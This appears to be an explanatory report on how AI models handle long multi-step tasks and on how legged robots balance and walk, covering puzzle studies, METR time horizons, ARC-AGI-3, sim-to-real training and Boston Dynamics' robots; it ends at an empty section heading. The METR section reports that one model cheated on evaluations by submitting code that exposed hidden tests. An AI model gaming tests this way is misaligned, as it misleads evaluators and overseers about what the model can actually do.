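In another puzzle, River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless his own agent is there too. Even with three pairs, who need only eleven crossings, Claude typically made its first illegal move around the fourth.

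A reply appeared within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote, made three objections:

- Long solutions may not fit in a model's permitted output, and some models had written that they were stopping to keep the answer short.
- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, yet the researchers had counted these cases as failures.
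- Several models could write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks.

The second objection is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from their analysis. The first objection explains little of the collapse, because on Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Lawsen answers that models misjudge their limits and stop too soon. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with eight disks came at around move 40, and stopping early does not explain a move that breaks the rules. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) retested the puzzle with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models and found no cut-off answers.

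*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) ruled out the output limit as the sole cause of failure by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi with about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks on and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly. In River Crossing, the model had little trouble when the boat held two, a version that can be solved only for up to three pairs, and it got 100 pairs across when the boat held four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

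The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of planning because one simple rule gives every move, leaving the player nothing to search for. Models that were given the method failed at the same puzzle sizes as models that were not. They failed to carry out a long procedure without error. Lawsen's program test supports this interpretation, since it shows that the models knew the method, which is in many textbooks, but not that they could carry it out move by move. The small River Crossing puzzles do require search, and results on them varied by model. Newer models also stay correct over many more steps on other problems. Corrêa and colleagues report that GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan in a domain about lifts.

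### How errors add up

LeCun's formula for compounding errors shows why long procedures require high accuracy at each step. A system that is 99 percent accurate per step completes 50 independent steps without error about 61 percent of the time. Raising accuracy to 99.9 percent per step increases that to about 95 percent.

The same formula gives the length of task that a system completes half the time, which is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9 percent. On a test of single steps, that improvement would be less than one percentage point, but it lets the system finish tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that progress which looks slow on short questions can be very fast on long tasks. The paper also finds that the assumptions behind the relation are too simple, because the accuracy of real models changes during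 a task and models sometimes correct their mistakes.

Engineers can also correct a model's errors from outside. The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, so a system needs an error rate below one in a million per move to have an even chance of finishing. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) finished it without a mistake by giving each move to a separate call of a language model, discarding answers that showed signs of trouble, and repeating the question until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. If errors are independent and one vote in a hundred is wrong, a wrong answer wins by four votes only about once in 100 million moves, even if all the wrong votes agree. But the researchers had to split the problem into single moves themselves, which is easy for this puzzle and much harder for a task such as organising a conference.

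### Tasks measured in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures performance on long tasks in a different unit, the time skilled professionals take to complete them. Its staff collect self-contained computer tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pay professionals to do them. An AI agent, a language model with software that lets it act on a computer, then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time the professionals took. The 50 percent time horizon is the professionals' completion time at which the agent's success rate on this curve is 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people.

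METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. The tasks involve planning, since an agent has to decide what to try, in what order, and what to do when an attempt fails. They also require programming and factual knowledge, so the horizon doesn't measure planning alone.

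Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and the half-life would be the 50 percent horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32), because an agent with an 80 percent chance of completing each of three stretches has a 0.8^3, or about 51 percent, chance of completing all three. For 99 percent reliability, tasks would have to be about 70 times shorter than for 50 percent.

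Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, doesn't fit this rule. METR initially estimated its 50 percent horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, so its 80 percent horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. At a constant failure rate, the model would have completed about 94 percent of 27-minute tasks rather than 80 percent. Part of the gap may be noise, since METR's current data put the 50 percent horizon anywhere between 2.7 and 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. But other models deviate in the same direction, and METR's original paper found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons.

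Such a curve means that an agent fails more often on short tasks than its headline figure suggests, and less often on very long ones. In February 2026, Ord withdrew his claim that the failure rate is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concluded from a new analysis of METR's data that an agent becomes less likely to fail in the next minute the further it gets into a task. People showed the same pattern more strongly, so a person with the same 50 percent horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks.

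Another explanation, which Ord raised in a footnote to his first paper, is that tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate within each task, with a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Its 50 percent horizon over all the tasks is about 3 hours and 14 minutes, and its 80 percent horizon is about 41 minutes. The ratio is roughly a fifth instead of a third, even though the failure rate never falls during a task.

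In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that METR's curves can't settle whether an agent's failure rate falls, stays level or rises during a task. All three patterns can produce exactly the same curve when the 80 percent horizon is less than a quarter of the 50 percent one, as with Opus 4.5. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. The chance of two successes in a row equals the chance of one if an agent either always or never solves a given task, but it is the square of that chance if all tasks of a given length are equally hard. Zhao applies this idea to five leading models in METR's older data and finds evidence against a falling failure rate. The method rests on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and in the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

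METR's own account of GPT-5 also shows that the model's reliability varies widely between tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt and failed another third on every attempt. For many tasks, it is therefore misleading to picture an agent that risks a slip at every step. Running the agent again helps only with the tasks it sometimes solves.

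### When the measure ran out

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Seven weeks later it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way, for instance by submitting code that revealed a task's hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes, but it considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

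METR therefore began to use other tasks. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used only five, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test that involves judging conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new edition of the horizon chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

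The new results differ between tasks that a program can check and tasks that require judgment. Progress on the first kind continued at an exponential pace, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Both tasks depend on judging whether something is worth doing, and reinforcement learning is hard to apply when no program can make that judgment.

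Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons also overstate what AI can do in ordinary research work. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on their employees' use of AI, and finds that agents succeed only at much shorter tasks. The length of tasks that agents at OpenAI complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies. These data are better evidence about real work than any benchmark, but they cover only a few months, and employees may hand over harder tasks as the models improve. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

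### Planning without a rulebook

Unlike these tests, ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games by ARC Prize, doesn't tell the system what the goal is. The player sees a grid and a few possible actions, and has to experiment to learn what the actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing what LeCun says machines lack, because a player has to build a model of an unfamiliar world before planning in it.

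Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the release in March 2026, at 0.50 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the software that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and 99.9 percent with a version that includes OpenAI's methods for managing which information the model keeps available. Much of the remaining gap therefore seems to come from difficulty keeping track of a long game. However, the games are small and fully visible on a screen, and a mistake wastes only a few moves.

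Research is harder to plan because nobody knows beforehand which plan will work or when the job is done. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering alone. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. Two papers are a very small sample, although another run on one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way.

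## How do legged robots balance, walk and run?

Legged locomotion, which includes climbing and recovering from falls, depends on very fast corrections because a robot that trips has less than a second before it hits the floor. Engineers first made these corrections with a few hand-written rules, then with programs that predict the robot's motion from a physical model. Since about 2019, they have increasingly used policies trained in simulation.

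Some early walking machines stayed balanced at every moment. A two-legged robot built by Kato's group in Japan around 1980 kept its centre of mass, the average position of its weight, above the foot on the ground throughout each step. It could have stopped at any moment without falling, but a single step took several seconds. A robot that must always keep its centre of mass above a foot on the ground cannot run, because both feet leave the ground during running.

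### Raibert's hopping machines

Marc Raibert, who later founded Boston Dynamics, studied balance in the 1980s with one-legged machines. A one-legged machine has to keep moving to stay upright, and its builders don't have to coordinate several legs. *Experiments in Balance With a 3D One-Legged Hopping Machine* (Raibert, Chepponis and Brown, 1984) describes one that hopped around an open floor without support. It had a rigid body and a springy leg that could lengthen and shorten. One set of actuators (devices that produce motion) swung the leg at the hip, and another pushed along the leg's length.

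The control program treated hopping as three separate problems:

- **Hopping height.** The leg pushes against the ground during each landing. Higher hops lose more energy, so the height settles where the losses equal the energy that the push adds.
- **Body attitude.** While the foot is on the ground, the hip applies a torque, or twisting force, that turns the body back towards upright. The torque grows with the tilt, and a second term damps the rotation. The program waits for the landing because the weight on the foot then keeps it from slipping.
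- **Forward speed.** While the machine is in the air, the program chooses where the foot will land.

The third control works by symmetry. If the body moves at speed v and the foot stays on the ground for a time T, the body travels a distance vT during that time. A foot that lands half this distance ahead of the body slows it during the first half of the contact and speeds it up equally during the second half. Raibert called this landing place the neutral point. A foot that lands further ahead slows the machine down, and one that lands closer speeds it up. Raibert, Brown and colleagues (1989), in *Dynamically Stable Legged Locomotion*, give the resulting rule:

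foot position ahead of the body = vT/2 + k(v − desired speed)

The constant k sets how strongly the program corrects an error in speed. If the machine moves at 2 metres per second and each contact lasts 0.2 seconds, the neutral point is 20 centimetres ahead. If the desired speed is 1.5 metres per second and k is 0.1 seconds, the foot lands 5 centimetres further forward and the machine slows down.

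The same rules worked for two legs. The program controlled the leg on the ground as if it were the only one and kept the other short, out of the way, until they swapped roles. A two-legged machine did flips in 1986, and by 1988 it had climbed stairs and reached 5.9 metres per second. But a mechanical constraint kept it from falling sideways, and it did not carry its own computer or power supply.

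### Balance as an upside-down pendulum

A simple physical model, the linear inverted pendulum, describes more exactly where a foot has to go. It treats the robot as a single mass that stays at a constant height h above the ground, on a weightless leg. The mass has horizontal position x, and the leg touches the ground at p.

Two forces act on the mass, which are its weight and the push from the ground along the leg. The height doesn't change, so the vertical part of the push must equal the weight, mg. The push follows the direction of the leg, so its horizontal part is to its vertical part as x − p is to h. That makes the horizontal force mg(x − p)/h, and dividing by the mass gives:

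acceleration = (g/h)(x − p)

A mass that is ahead of the foot accelerates forwards, moving even further ahead. With hips 0.9 metres high, a robot that starts at rest with its mass 1 centimetre ahead of its support will be about 14 centimetres ahead after one second. Taller robots tip more slowly, but weight makes no difference because it cancels out of the equation.

Real feet have an area, and the ground pushes up on every part of the sole. Together these pushes have the same effect as a single force at one point, called the zero-moment point because the pushes have no tendency to tip the foot about it. This point is p in the equation above. People standing still move it all the time by pressing harder with their toes or heels. It can't leave the support polygon, the area that the feet on the ground enclose, because the ground can push a foot up but can't pull it down. When the point reaches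 the edge of the foot, the foot starts to tip.

To find out where a moving robot must step to come to rest, engineers calculate its capture point:

capture point = x + v/ω, where ω = √(g/h)

This follows from the equation for acceleration. The capture point, ξ, changes at the rate v + (acceleration)/ω. Substituting the acceleration turns this into ω(ξ − p). If the robot puts its foot on the capture point, ξ − p is zero and the capture point stops moving. The mass slows as it approaches this point and comes to rest above the foot.

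For hips 0.9 metres high, ω is about 3.3 per second. At a speed of 1 metre per second, the capture point is 1/3.3 metres, or about 30 centimetres, ahead of the hips. The model also predicts what happens if the foot misses:

| Where the foot lands | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 25 cm ahead | Passes over the foot at 0.56 m/s and keeps going, so it needs another step |
| 30.3 cm ahead | Comes to rest above the foot, with about 1 cm left to go after one second |
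| 35 cm ahead | Stops about 18 cm short of the foot and falls backwards |

An error of 5 centimetres decides whether this robot stops, but a robot with real feet can correct small errors by shifting the pressure within the sole. The capture point also determines whether a robot needs to step after a push. *Push Recovery of a Humanoid Robot Based on Model Predictive Control* (2016) explains that the robot can recover on the spot if the point is still inside the support polygon. Otherwise it must step, and if its leg can't reach far enough, one step will not stop it. A push that sets a standing robot moving at 0.5 metres per second shifts the capture point 15 centimetres, which is often past the toes.

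Like the capture point, Raibert's rule for a desired speed of zero puts the foot ahead by the current speed times a fixed number of seconds. The pendulum model gives that number from the height of the hips, although the springy leg of a running robot fits the model only roughly.

The calculation worked on real humanoids, robots shaped roughly like people. *Torque-Controlled Stepping-Strategy Push Recovery* (2017) uses it to make iCub, a humanoid with 53 degrees of freedom, step when pushed, and mentions that other engineers had used it to stabilise the walk of Boston Dynamics' Atlas. Even so, Kasaei, Lau and Pereira (2019) noted in *Comparison Study of Well-Known Inverted Pendulum Models for Balance Recovery* that many humanoids walked stably but fewer recovered well from a push. In their simulations, the best model added a flywheel to the pendulum to represent the rotation of the upper body,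 which people also use when they swing their arms to keep from falling off a kerb.

### Model predictive control

A single mass on a weightless leg is a poor model of a robot doing a backflip. Earlier versions of Atlas used a more general method called model predictive control. The controller measures the robot's state, searches through actions the robot could take now and in the near future, predicts their results with a physical model, and picks the best. The robot starts to carry out the chosen actions, and the controller then measures again and repeats the search. If a foot slips, the next search starts from the robot's new position.

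This is planning, as in LeCun's slower mode of action. Engineers could supply the world model themselves here, because Newton's laws describe how a body moves under given forces.

To run over a parkour course, Atlas needed this controller plus a library of movements, such as jumps and vaults, that engineers had computed in advance, and a rough map that listed the stunts, according to Boston Dynamics' *Flipping the Script with Atlas*. The robot located the actual boxes with a depth camera that measured distances 15 times a second. If somebody moved a box half a metre, Atlas found it and jumped there, but if the box was too far away, the robot stopped. The controller adjusted forces, posture and timing, so a jump designed for a 40-centimetre platform also worked from 52 centimetres, but it could not take Atlas from a fast jog into a backflip.

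A simple model of the robot leaves out details that matter, but a detailed one may take too long to compute. The parkour controller considered only the robot's centre of mass and overall inertia (its resistance to changes in motion). Boston Dynamics' *Picking Up Momentum* describes a later version that included every joint and the forces between the robot and an object in its hands. With this version, Atlas could lean back before lifting something heavy, and it jogged over boxes carrying a 16-kilogram bar. In a simulated test, a basketball hit Atlas at 20 metres per second while the robot stood on one foot. It stayed up only when it held a long pole.

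The method's main weakness is that an inaccurate model usually makes Atlas fall, according to Boston Dynamics. Even after measuring a robot's limbs in the workshop, engineers can't know in advance whether a particular stone will roll.

### Training a policy in simulation

Reinforcement learning can prepare a robot for such surprises without anyone describing each one. But a robot learning to walk by trial and error falls constantly at first. Training a physical robot this way could take weeks or months and would damage it. Falls in simulation do no damage, so engineers can train a policy there and then use it on a physical robot. This is called sim-to-real transfer, and it works only if the simulation resembles the real robot closely enough.

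In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues transferred motor skills learned in simulation to ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs about 32 kilograms and has 12 motorised joints. Their simulation ran about a thousand times faster than real time on an ordinary desktop computer.

The policy was a small neural network that ran 200 times a second. Its inputs were the direction of gravity, the height and motion of the body, the angle and speed of each joint, a short record of how the joints had just moved, its own previous output, and a command. The command specified a forward speed, a sideways speed and a rate of turning. The network's output was a target angle for each joint, which a simple formula converted into torque:

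torque = 50 × (target angle − actual angle) − 0.1 × joint speed

A joint that is 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from its target receives 10 newton metres of torque. Each joint therefore behaves like a soft spring and often doesn't reach its target. The policy learned to use targets that the leg can't reach to make the foot press on the ground. Target angles also made training easier than direct control of torque would have, because a robot more or less stands when an untrained policy outputs angles but falls over when it outputs random torques.

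The reward was higher when the robot moved at the commanded speed, and penalties discouraged wasteful or violent movement. If the penalties were strong from the start, the robot learned to stand still, which avoided most of them. Hwangbo and colleagues therefore multiplied the penalties by a factor that began at 0.3 and rose towards 1, so the robot learned to walk before it learned to move efficiently and smoothly.

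The simulation accurately computed how the rigid limbs moved, but not how the motors behaved, with their gears, springs and delays. The researchers therefore recorded the physical joints for less than four minutes and trained a second network to predict each joint's torque from its recent motion. Its average error was 0.74 newton metres, compared with 3.55 for a model that assumed perfect motors. When they instead trained walking policies with simulated perfect motors or a hand-written motor model, the real robot fell before completing a step.

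To cover the remaining errors, the researchers trained the policy on 30 versions of the robot. The masses of the parts varied by up to 15 percent and the centres of mass by up to 2 centimetres, and the simulated sensors gave noisy readings. A policy that works on all of these versions doesn't depend on the exact properties of any one of them, so it is more likely to work on the physical robot.

Training the robot to walk took four hours, in which it completed nine days of simulated practice. Training it to get up after a fall took eleven hours. On the physical robot, Hwangbo and colleagues measured a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, 25 percent above ANYmal's previous record. The robot also got up from all nine positions in which they placed it, including one that was almost upside down. The walking policy's average speed error was 0.14 metres per second, compared with 0.23 for the best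 hand-designed controller for the same robot.

These results are better evidence for the method than for the robot's athletic ability, since 1.5 metres per second is a brisk human walk and other four-legged robots had already run several times faster. The tests took place on flat ground in a laboratory. People still had to design the reward, adjusting it for about two days for walking and about a week for getting up safely.

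### Rough ground, without sight

Mud, snow and undergrowth are hard to walk on and hard to assess with a camera. A camera can't measure how slippery a surface is, and the top of tall grass can look like the ground in its images. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained ANYmal to cross such terrain without a camera, sensing only its joints and the motion of its body.

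When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to this problem, the policy received too little useful feedback to learn even to balance, so they split the training into two stages. In the first, they used reinforcement learning to train a "teacher" policy with information that only a simulator can provide, including the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the friction and the contact forces. In the second, they trained a "student" policy to reproduce the teacher's actions using two seconds of readings from the robot's own sensors.

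Lee and colleagues let the student control the simulated robot during the second stage to cover situations that the teacher's own runs would have missed. For each state the student reached, the teacher supplied the action it would have taken, so the training data included the student's mistakes and how to recover from them.

The two seconds of readings partly make up for the robot's inability to see the ground. When a leg hits a step, its joints stop earlier than expected, and the policy can use that difference for the next movement. ANYmal showed a reflex that nobody had programmed. On flat ground it lifted its left front foot about 13 centimetres, but after the foot caught on a 17-centimetre step, the robot lifted it as high as 22.5 centimetres and cleared the step.

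The training program also selected the terrain, favouring hills, steps and stairs that the current policy could cross in 50 to 90 percent of attempts. Policies trained on randomly chosen terrain did worse.

The policy was trained only on hard simulated ground, yet it worked on mud, moss, snow and loose rubble, and in running water. On moss the robot walked at 0.45 metres per second, compared with 0.20 under an older, hand-designed controller, which failed in thick vegetation. The policy also coped with a 10-kilogram load, which was absent from the simulation. One likely reason is that very different surfaces disturb a leg in similar ways, by making it slip, stick or stop early, and the simulated robot had been trained with changing friction and sudden pushes.

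The strongest evidence of reliability comes from the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The policy controlled two robots in four 60-minute missions, with no physical help allowed, and Lee and colleagues report no failures.

They also report that the policy had only one gait, a trot, and adjusted a basic stepping rhythm that they had written by hand. Because the robot couldn't see, it walked cautiously and would have walked off a cliff if told to. In 2022 the same five researchers and Takahiro Miki published *Learning Robust Perceptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots in the Wild*, in which the robot also perceives the terrain ahead. According to *PA-LOCO* (2024), other groups also extended the teacher-student method by giving the student depth perception.

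### Humanoids in fifteen minutes

Two-legged robots are harder to control because their support polygon is smaller and they usually have more joints, but training has become much quicker. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for two commercial humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes on a single gaming graphics card.

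Training is fast because the method simulates thousands of robots in parallel and learns repeatedly from stored data, which the usual algorithm discards after each update of the policy. Speed matters because engineers rarely succeed the first time. They try a policy on the physical robot, find an error in the simulation, correct it and train again.

Many earlier rewards for humanoids had more than 20 terms. Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten:

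| Part of the reward | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Reward for matching the commanded speed and turning rate | Makes the robot walk |
| Reward for following a target foot height | Guides the swinging leg |
| Reward for every moment without a fall | Keeps the robot up |
| Penalty for a tilted torso | Keeps the body upright |
| Penalty for straying from a default posture | Avoids extreme joint angles |
| Penalty for crossed or badly turned feet | Prevents tripping |
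| Penalty for abrupt changes in output | Makes movement smooth |

No term in the reward describes a step. Walking emerges because it lets a two-legged body reach the commanded speed without falling. As in the work on ANYmal, the penalties started small and grew during training.

The simulation varied the robot's mass, the friction of the ground, the stiffness of the joints and the delay before a command took effect. It also pushed the robot every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in a harder version. The program set one in five new commands to a speed of zero so that the robot would also learn to stand.

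To teach a robot movements such as a dance, which a commanded speed is not enough to specify, engineers record a person, convert the recording to the robot's proportions and reward the policy for staying close to it at every moment. The recording gives the body's positions, and the policy has to find forces that produce them without the robot falling. Seo and colleagues trained such policies with more than 16,000 simulated robots on four larger graphics processors. A physical G1 then performed a dance of over two minutes, and other policies reproduced recordings of a person lifting a box and pushing.

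Their learning curves come from simulation. The demonstrations on physical robots show that the skills transfer from simulation, but they are weaker evidence of reliability than the four underground missions. A robot that follows a recording also doesn't decide what to do next, because the recording contains the whole plan.

Walking policies in general receive a direction or speed from a person or a separate navigation program, and only work out the next movement of the joints. Hwangbo and colleagues' network did this calculation in 25 millionths of a second. Scott Kuindersma, who worked on Atlas for many years, said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that a trained policy now handles balance and coordination, and that modelling the leg as a pendulum has "gone by the wayside". The physics of the pendulum still applies, but the controller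 no longer searches for a plan while the robot moves, so robots have become better at walking without becoming better at planning.

### Motors that give way

Better training would have achieved less with the motors of the 1990s. A walking robot's foot hits the ground at every step, often slightly earlier or later than expected, and a stiff joint passes the shock to its gears.

Boston Dynamics' early machines used hydraulic actuators, in which a pump drives fluid through cylinders. These are powerful, and an engine running on ordinary fuel can drive the pump. But Hwangbo and colleagues point out that such robots are noisy, produce smoke and usually weigh more than 40 kilograms. Electric motors avoid these problems but turn fast with little torque, so designers usually add gears. A gear that multiplies the torque by 100 also makes the motor's effective inertia at the joint 10,000 times larger,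 because inertia scales with the square of the gear ratio. When something strikes the leg, the joint hardly moves, and the gear teeth absorb the impact.

ANYmal's designers put a spring between the gears and the joint. The spring absorbs shocks, and sensors measure how far it bends to determine the torque. However, the design is expensive and complicated, and it loses some power.

Sangbae Kim of MIT took another approach with his Cheetah robots. His quasi-direct drive actuators use strong motors with much less gearing. At a gear ratio of 6, for example, the motor's inertia is only 36 times larger at the joint, so the leg yields when the ground pushes back. The gears also lose little torque to friction, so the torque at the joint is nearly proportional to the electric current. The robot can therefore estimate the force on its leg from the current, without a separate force sensor.

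Kim told Quanta Magazine that people had tried reinforcement learning on robots before, but that with conventional motors "the robot just breaks" when the policy makes a mistake. He credits reinforcement learning with solving much of two-legged locomotion and calls the hardware "the enabler". He pioneered the actuators, so he has an interest in this view, and ANYmal's results show that springs can partly serve the same purpose. But his explanation accounts for when the method spread, since these motors became cheaper and easier to buy over the past decade.

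### Where the controllers still fail

In March 2026 Quanta Magazine asked Kuindersma and Jonathan Hurst, a founder of Agility Robotics, whether their companies' humanoids could handle any staircase or doorway. Hurst answered "Not reliably", and Kuindersma did not consider the problem completely solved. Both robots can manage some stairs and doors. A door is harder than open ground because the robot has to push or pull something while it balances, and the force needed varies from door to door.

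Each policy also handles only a narrow range of tasks. Hwangbo and colleagues needed separate networks for walking and getting up, and found that a network from a single training session didn't generalise across tasks. Seo and colleagues end a simulated walk as soon as any part of the robot except its feet touches the ground, so their walking policy never practises getting up.

Engineers find it hard to predict such failures. With the pendulum model, they can calculate roughly whether a given push will make the robot fall. They have no comparable formula for a trained network, so they look for its weaknesses by testing it. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, compared the field to the study of electricity in Volta's time, when people could produce effects long before anyone wrote down the governing equations.

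An undetected weakness matters more when people are nearby. A 70-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor releases up to about 600 joules when it falls, roughly the energy of a 20-kilogram sack dropped from 3 metres. Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that engineers still have problems to solve before people can safely be close to walking two-legged robots.

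## How good are legged robots now, at Boston Dynamics and elsewhere?

The fastest humanoids can now outrun any person on a flat track, and four-legged robots walk inspection rounds in factories for months at a time. Humanoids have done far less useful work than four-legged robots. In autumn 2026, Boston Dynamics was still training its humanoid, Atlas, to put car parts in the right order.

### From BigDog to Atlas

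Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992. The company became known for BigDog, a four-legged machine from 2005 that DARPA funded to carry equipment over ground too rough for vehicles. A petrol engine drove its hydraulic legs. In a 2008 video it slipped on ice, scrambled and stayed upright. But the engine was loud enough to reveal soldiers' positions, and the US Marines abandoned a larger successor in 2015, partly because of the noise.

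The first Atlas, in 2013, was also hydraulic. Boston Dynamics built it for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest. At the final in June 2015, remote operators had their robots drive a car, open a door, turn a valve, cross rubble and climb stairs. Several teams used Atlas. Many robots fell, some at the door. The winner, DRC-HUBO from the South Korean university KAIST, avoided much of the risk of falling by kneeling and rolling on wheels.

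Atlas later ran, danced and did backflips, but it remained a research machine. The company replaced it in April 2024 with an all-electric version that is simpler and quieter and uses less energy, according to Boston Dynamics (2026). CBS News' *How Boston Dynamics upgraded the Atlas robot* reports that the Atlas its reporters met in 2021 could run and jump but moved stiffly. The new one does cartwheels and gets up from the floor using only its feet. No wires cross its rotating joints, so it can turn its head, arms and torso all the way round, and it swivels at the waist to walk the other way.

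Atlas can learn from recordings of people, as the G1 learned its dance. A CBS reporter did jumping jacks in a motion-capture suit, and 4,000 simulated copies of Atlas practised from the recording for six hours, according to The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics shows Atlas humanoid working at Georgia Hyundai plant* (2026).

In January 2026 Boston Dynamics introduced a version of its humanoid robot Atlas for sale. It has 56 degrees of freedom, reaches 2.3 metres and can lift 50 kilograms, according to the company's press release (2026). At the launch in Las Vegas, an engineer steered a prototype from nearby as it walked around the stage for several minutes and waved to the crowd without a visible mistake, as WBUR's *Hyundai and Boston Dynamics unveil humanoid robot Atlas at CES* (2026) reports.

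All of the first year's production went to Google DeepMind and the carmaker Hyundai. Neither order is strong evidence that the robot pays for itself, because Google DeepMind is a research partner and Hyundai has controlled Boston Dynamics since 2021. Hyundai bought the last outside shares in July 2026, according to WardsAuto.

### What the robots do at work

Spot, a four-legged robot that went on sale in 2020, has the longest working record. It walks a set route through a plant and checks the equipment along the way. Boston Dynamics reports that it had placed more than 2,000 robots with customers by the beginning of 2026, though this count includes Stretch, a wheeled robot that moves boxes.

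The most detailed recent figures come from GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker that has used Spot in Vermont for more than four years. In April 2026 two Spots started work at its site in Singapore, on the floors beneath the clean rooms. According to Boston Dynamics (2026), by mid-November they had travelled nearly 900 kilometres and completed more than 90,000 inspections, and 99 percent of their missions had succeeded. Each robot therefore averaged about 2 kilometres and 200 inspections a day.

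The 99 percent figure means little because the companies don't define a mission. If a mission is one daily patrol, each robot fails about once every three months. If the robot sets out ten times a day, it fails every ten days. The figures also don't show how often staff had to rescue a robot, and a factory floor is much easier ground than a forest. The figures are still better evidence of reliability than any video, because they cover months of routine work. By comparison, ANYmal's impressive success underground rested on four one-hour missions. GlobalFoundries is also expanding its use of Spot to New York and Dresden, which suggests that the robots don't often get stuck.

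Atlas has demonstrated much less. In October 2025 a research version, 1.75 metres tall and weighing 90 kilograms, sorted roof racks without human help at Hyundai's car plant near Savannah, Georgia, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*. The job, called part sequencing, is to put parts in the order the assembly line will need them. Boston Dynamics calls this the robot's first deployment, but The Robot Report writes that Atlas "practiced" the job while workers watched, which seems more accurate. Neither article mentions how many racks Atlas sorted or dropped, or how fast it worked.

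Hyundai has since built a training centre on the same site, with car bodies, parts racks and workbenches laid out as in a real factory. It opened on a trial basis in June 2026 and fully in September, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (2026). Atlas is learning to prepare materials for transport and to put parts in assembly order, so a year after the first test it was still practising much the same job. IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026) reports that trainers control it remotely. Korea JoongAng Daily's *From robot stunts to real work* describes footage from the centre in which Atlas bends down, grips a car wheel with both hands and lifts it, while researchers follow every movement on monitors.

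GlobalFoundries will be the first customer outside the car industry to try Atlas. Tests there begin in early 2027 and will first explore which jobs a humanoid could do in a chip factory, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026). Boston Dynamics has sold Spot for one clear purpose, inspection, which requires little more than walking and looking. Atlas also has to handle parts, and its hands became good enough for factory work well after its legs did.

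### Faster than any runner

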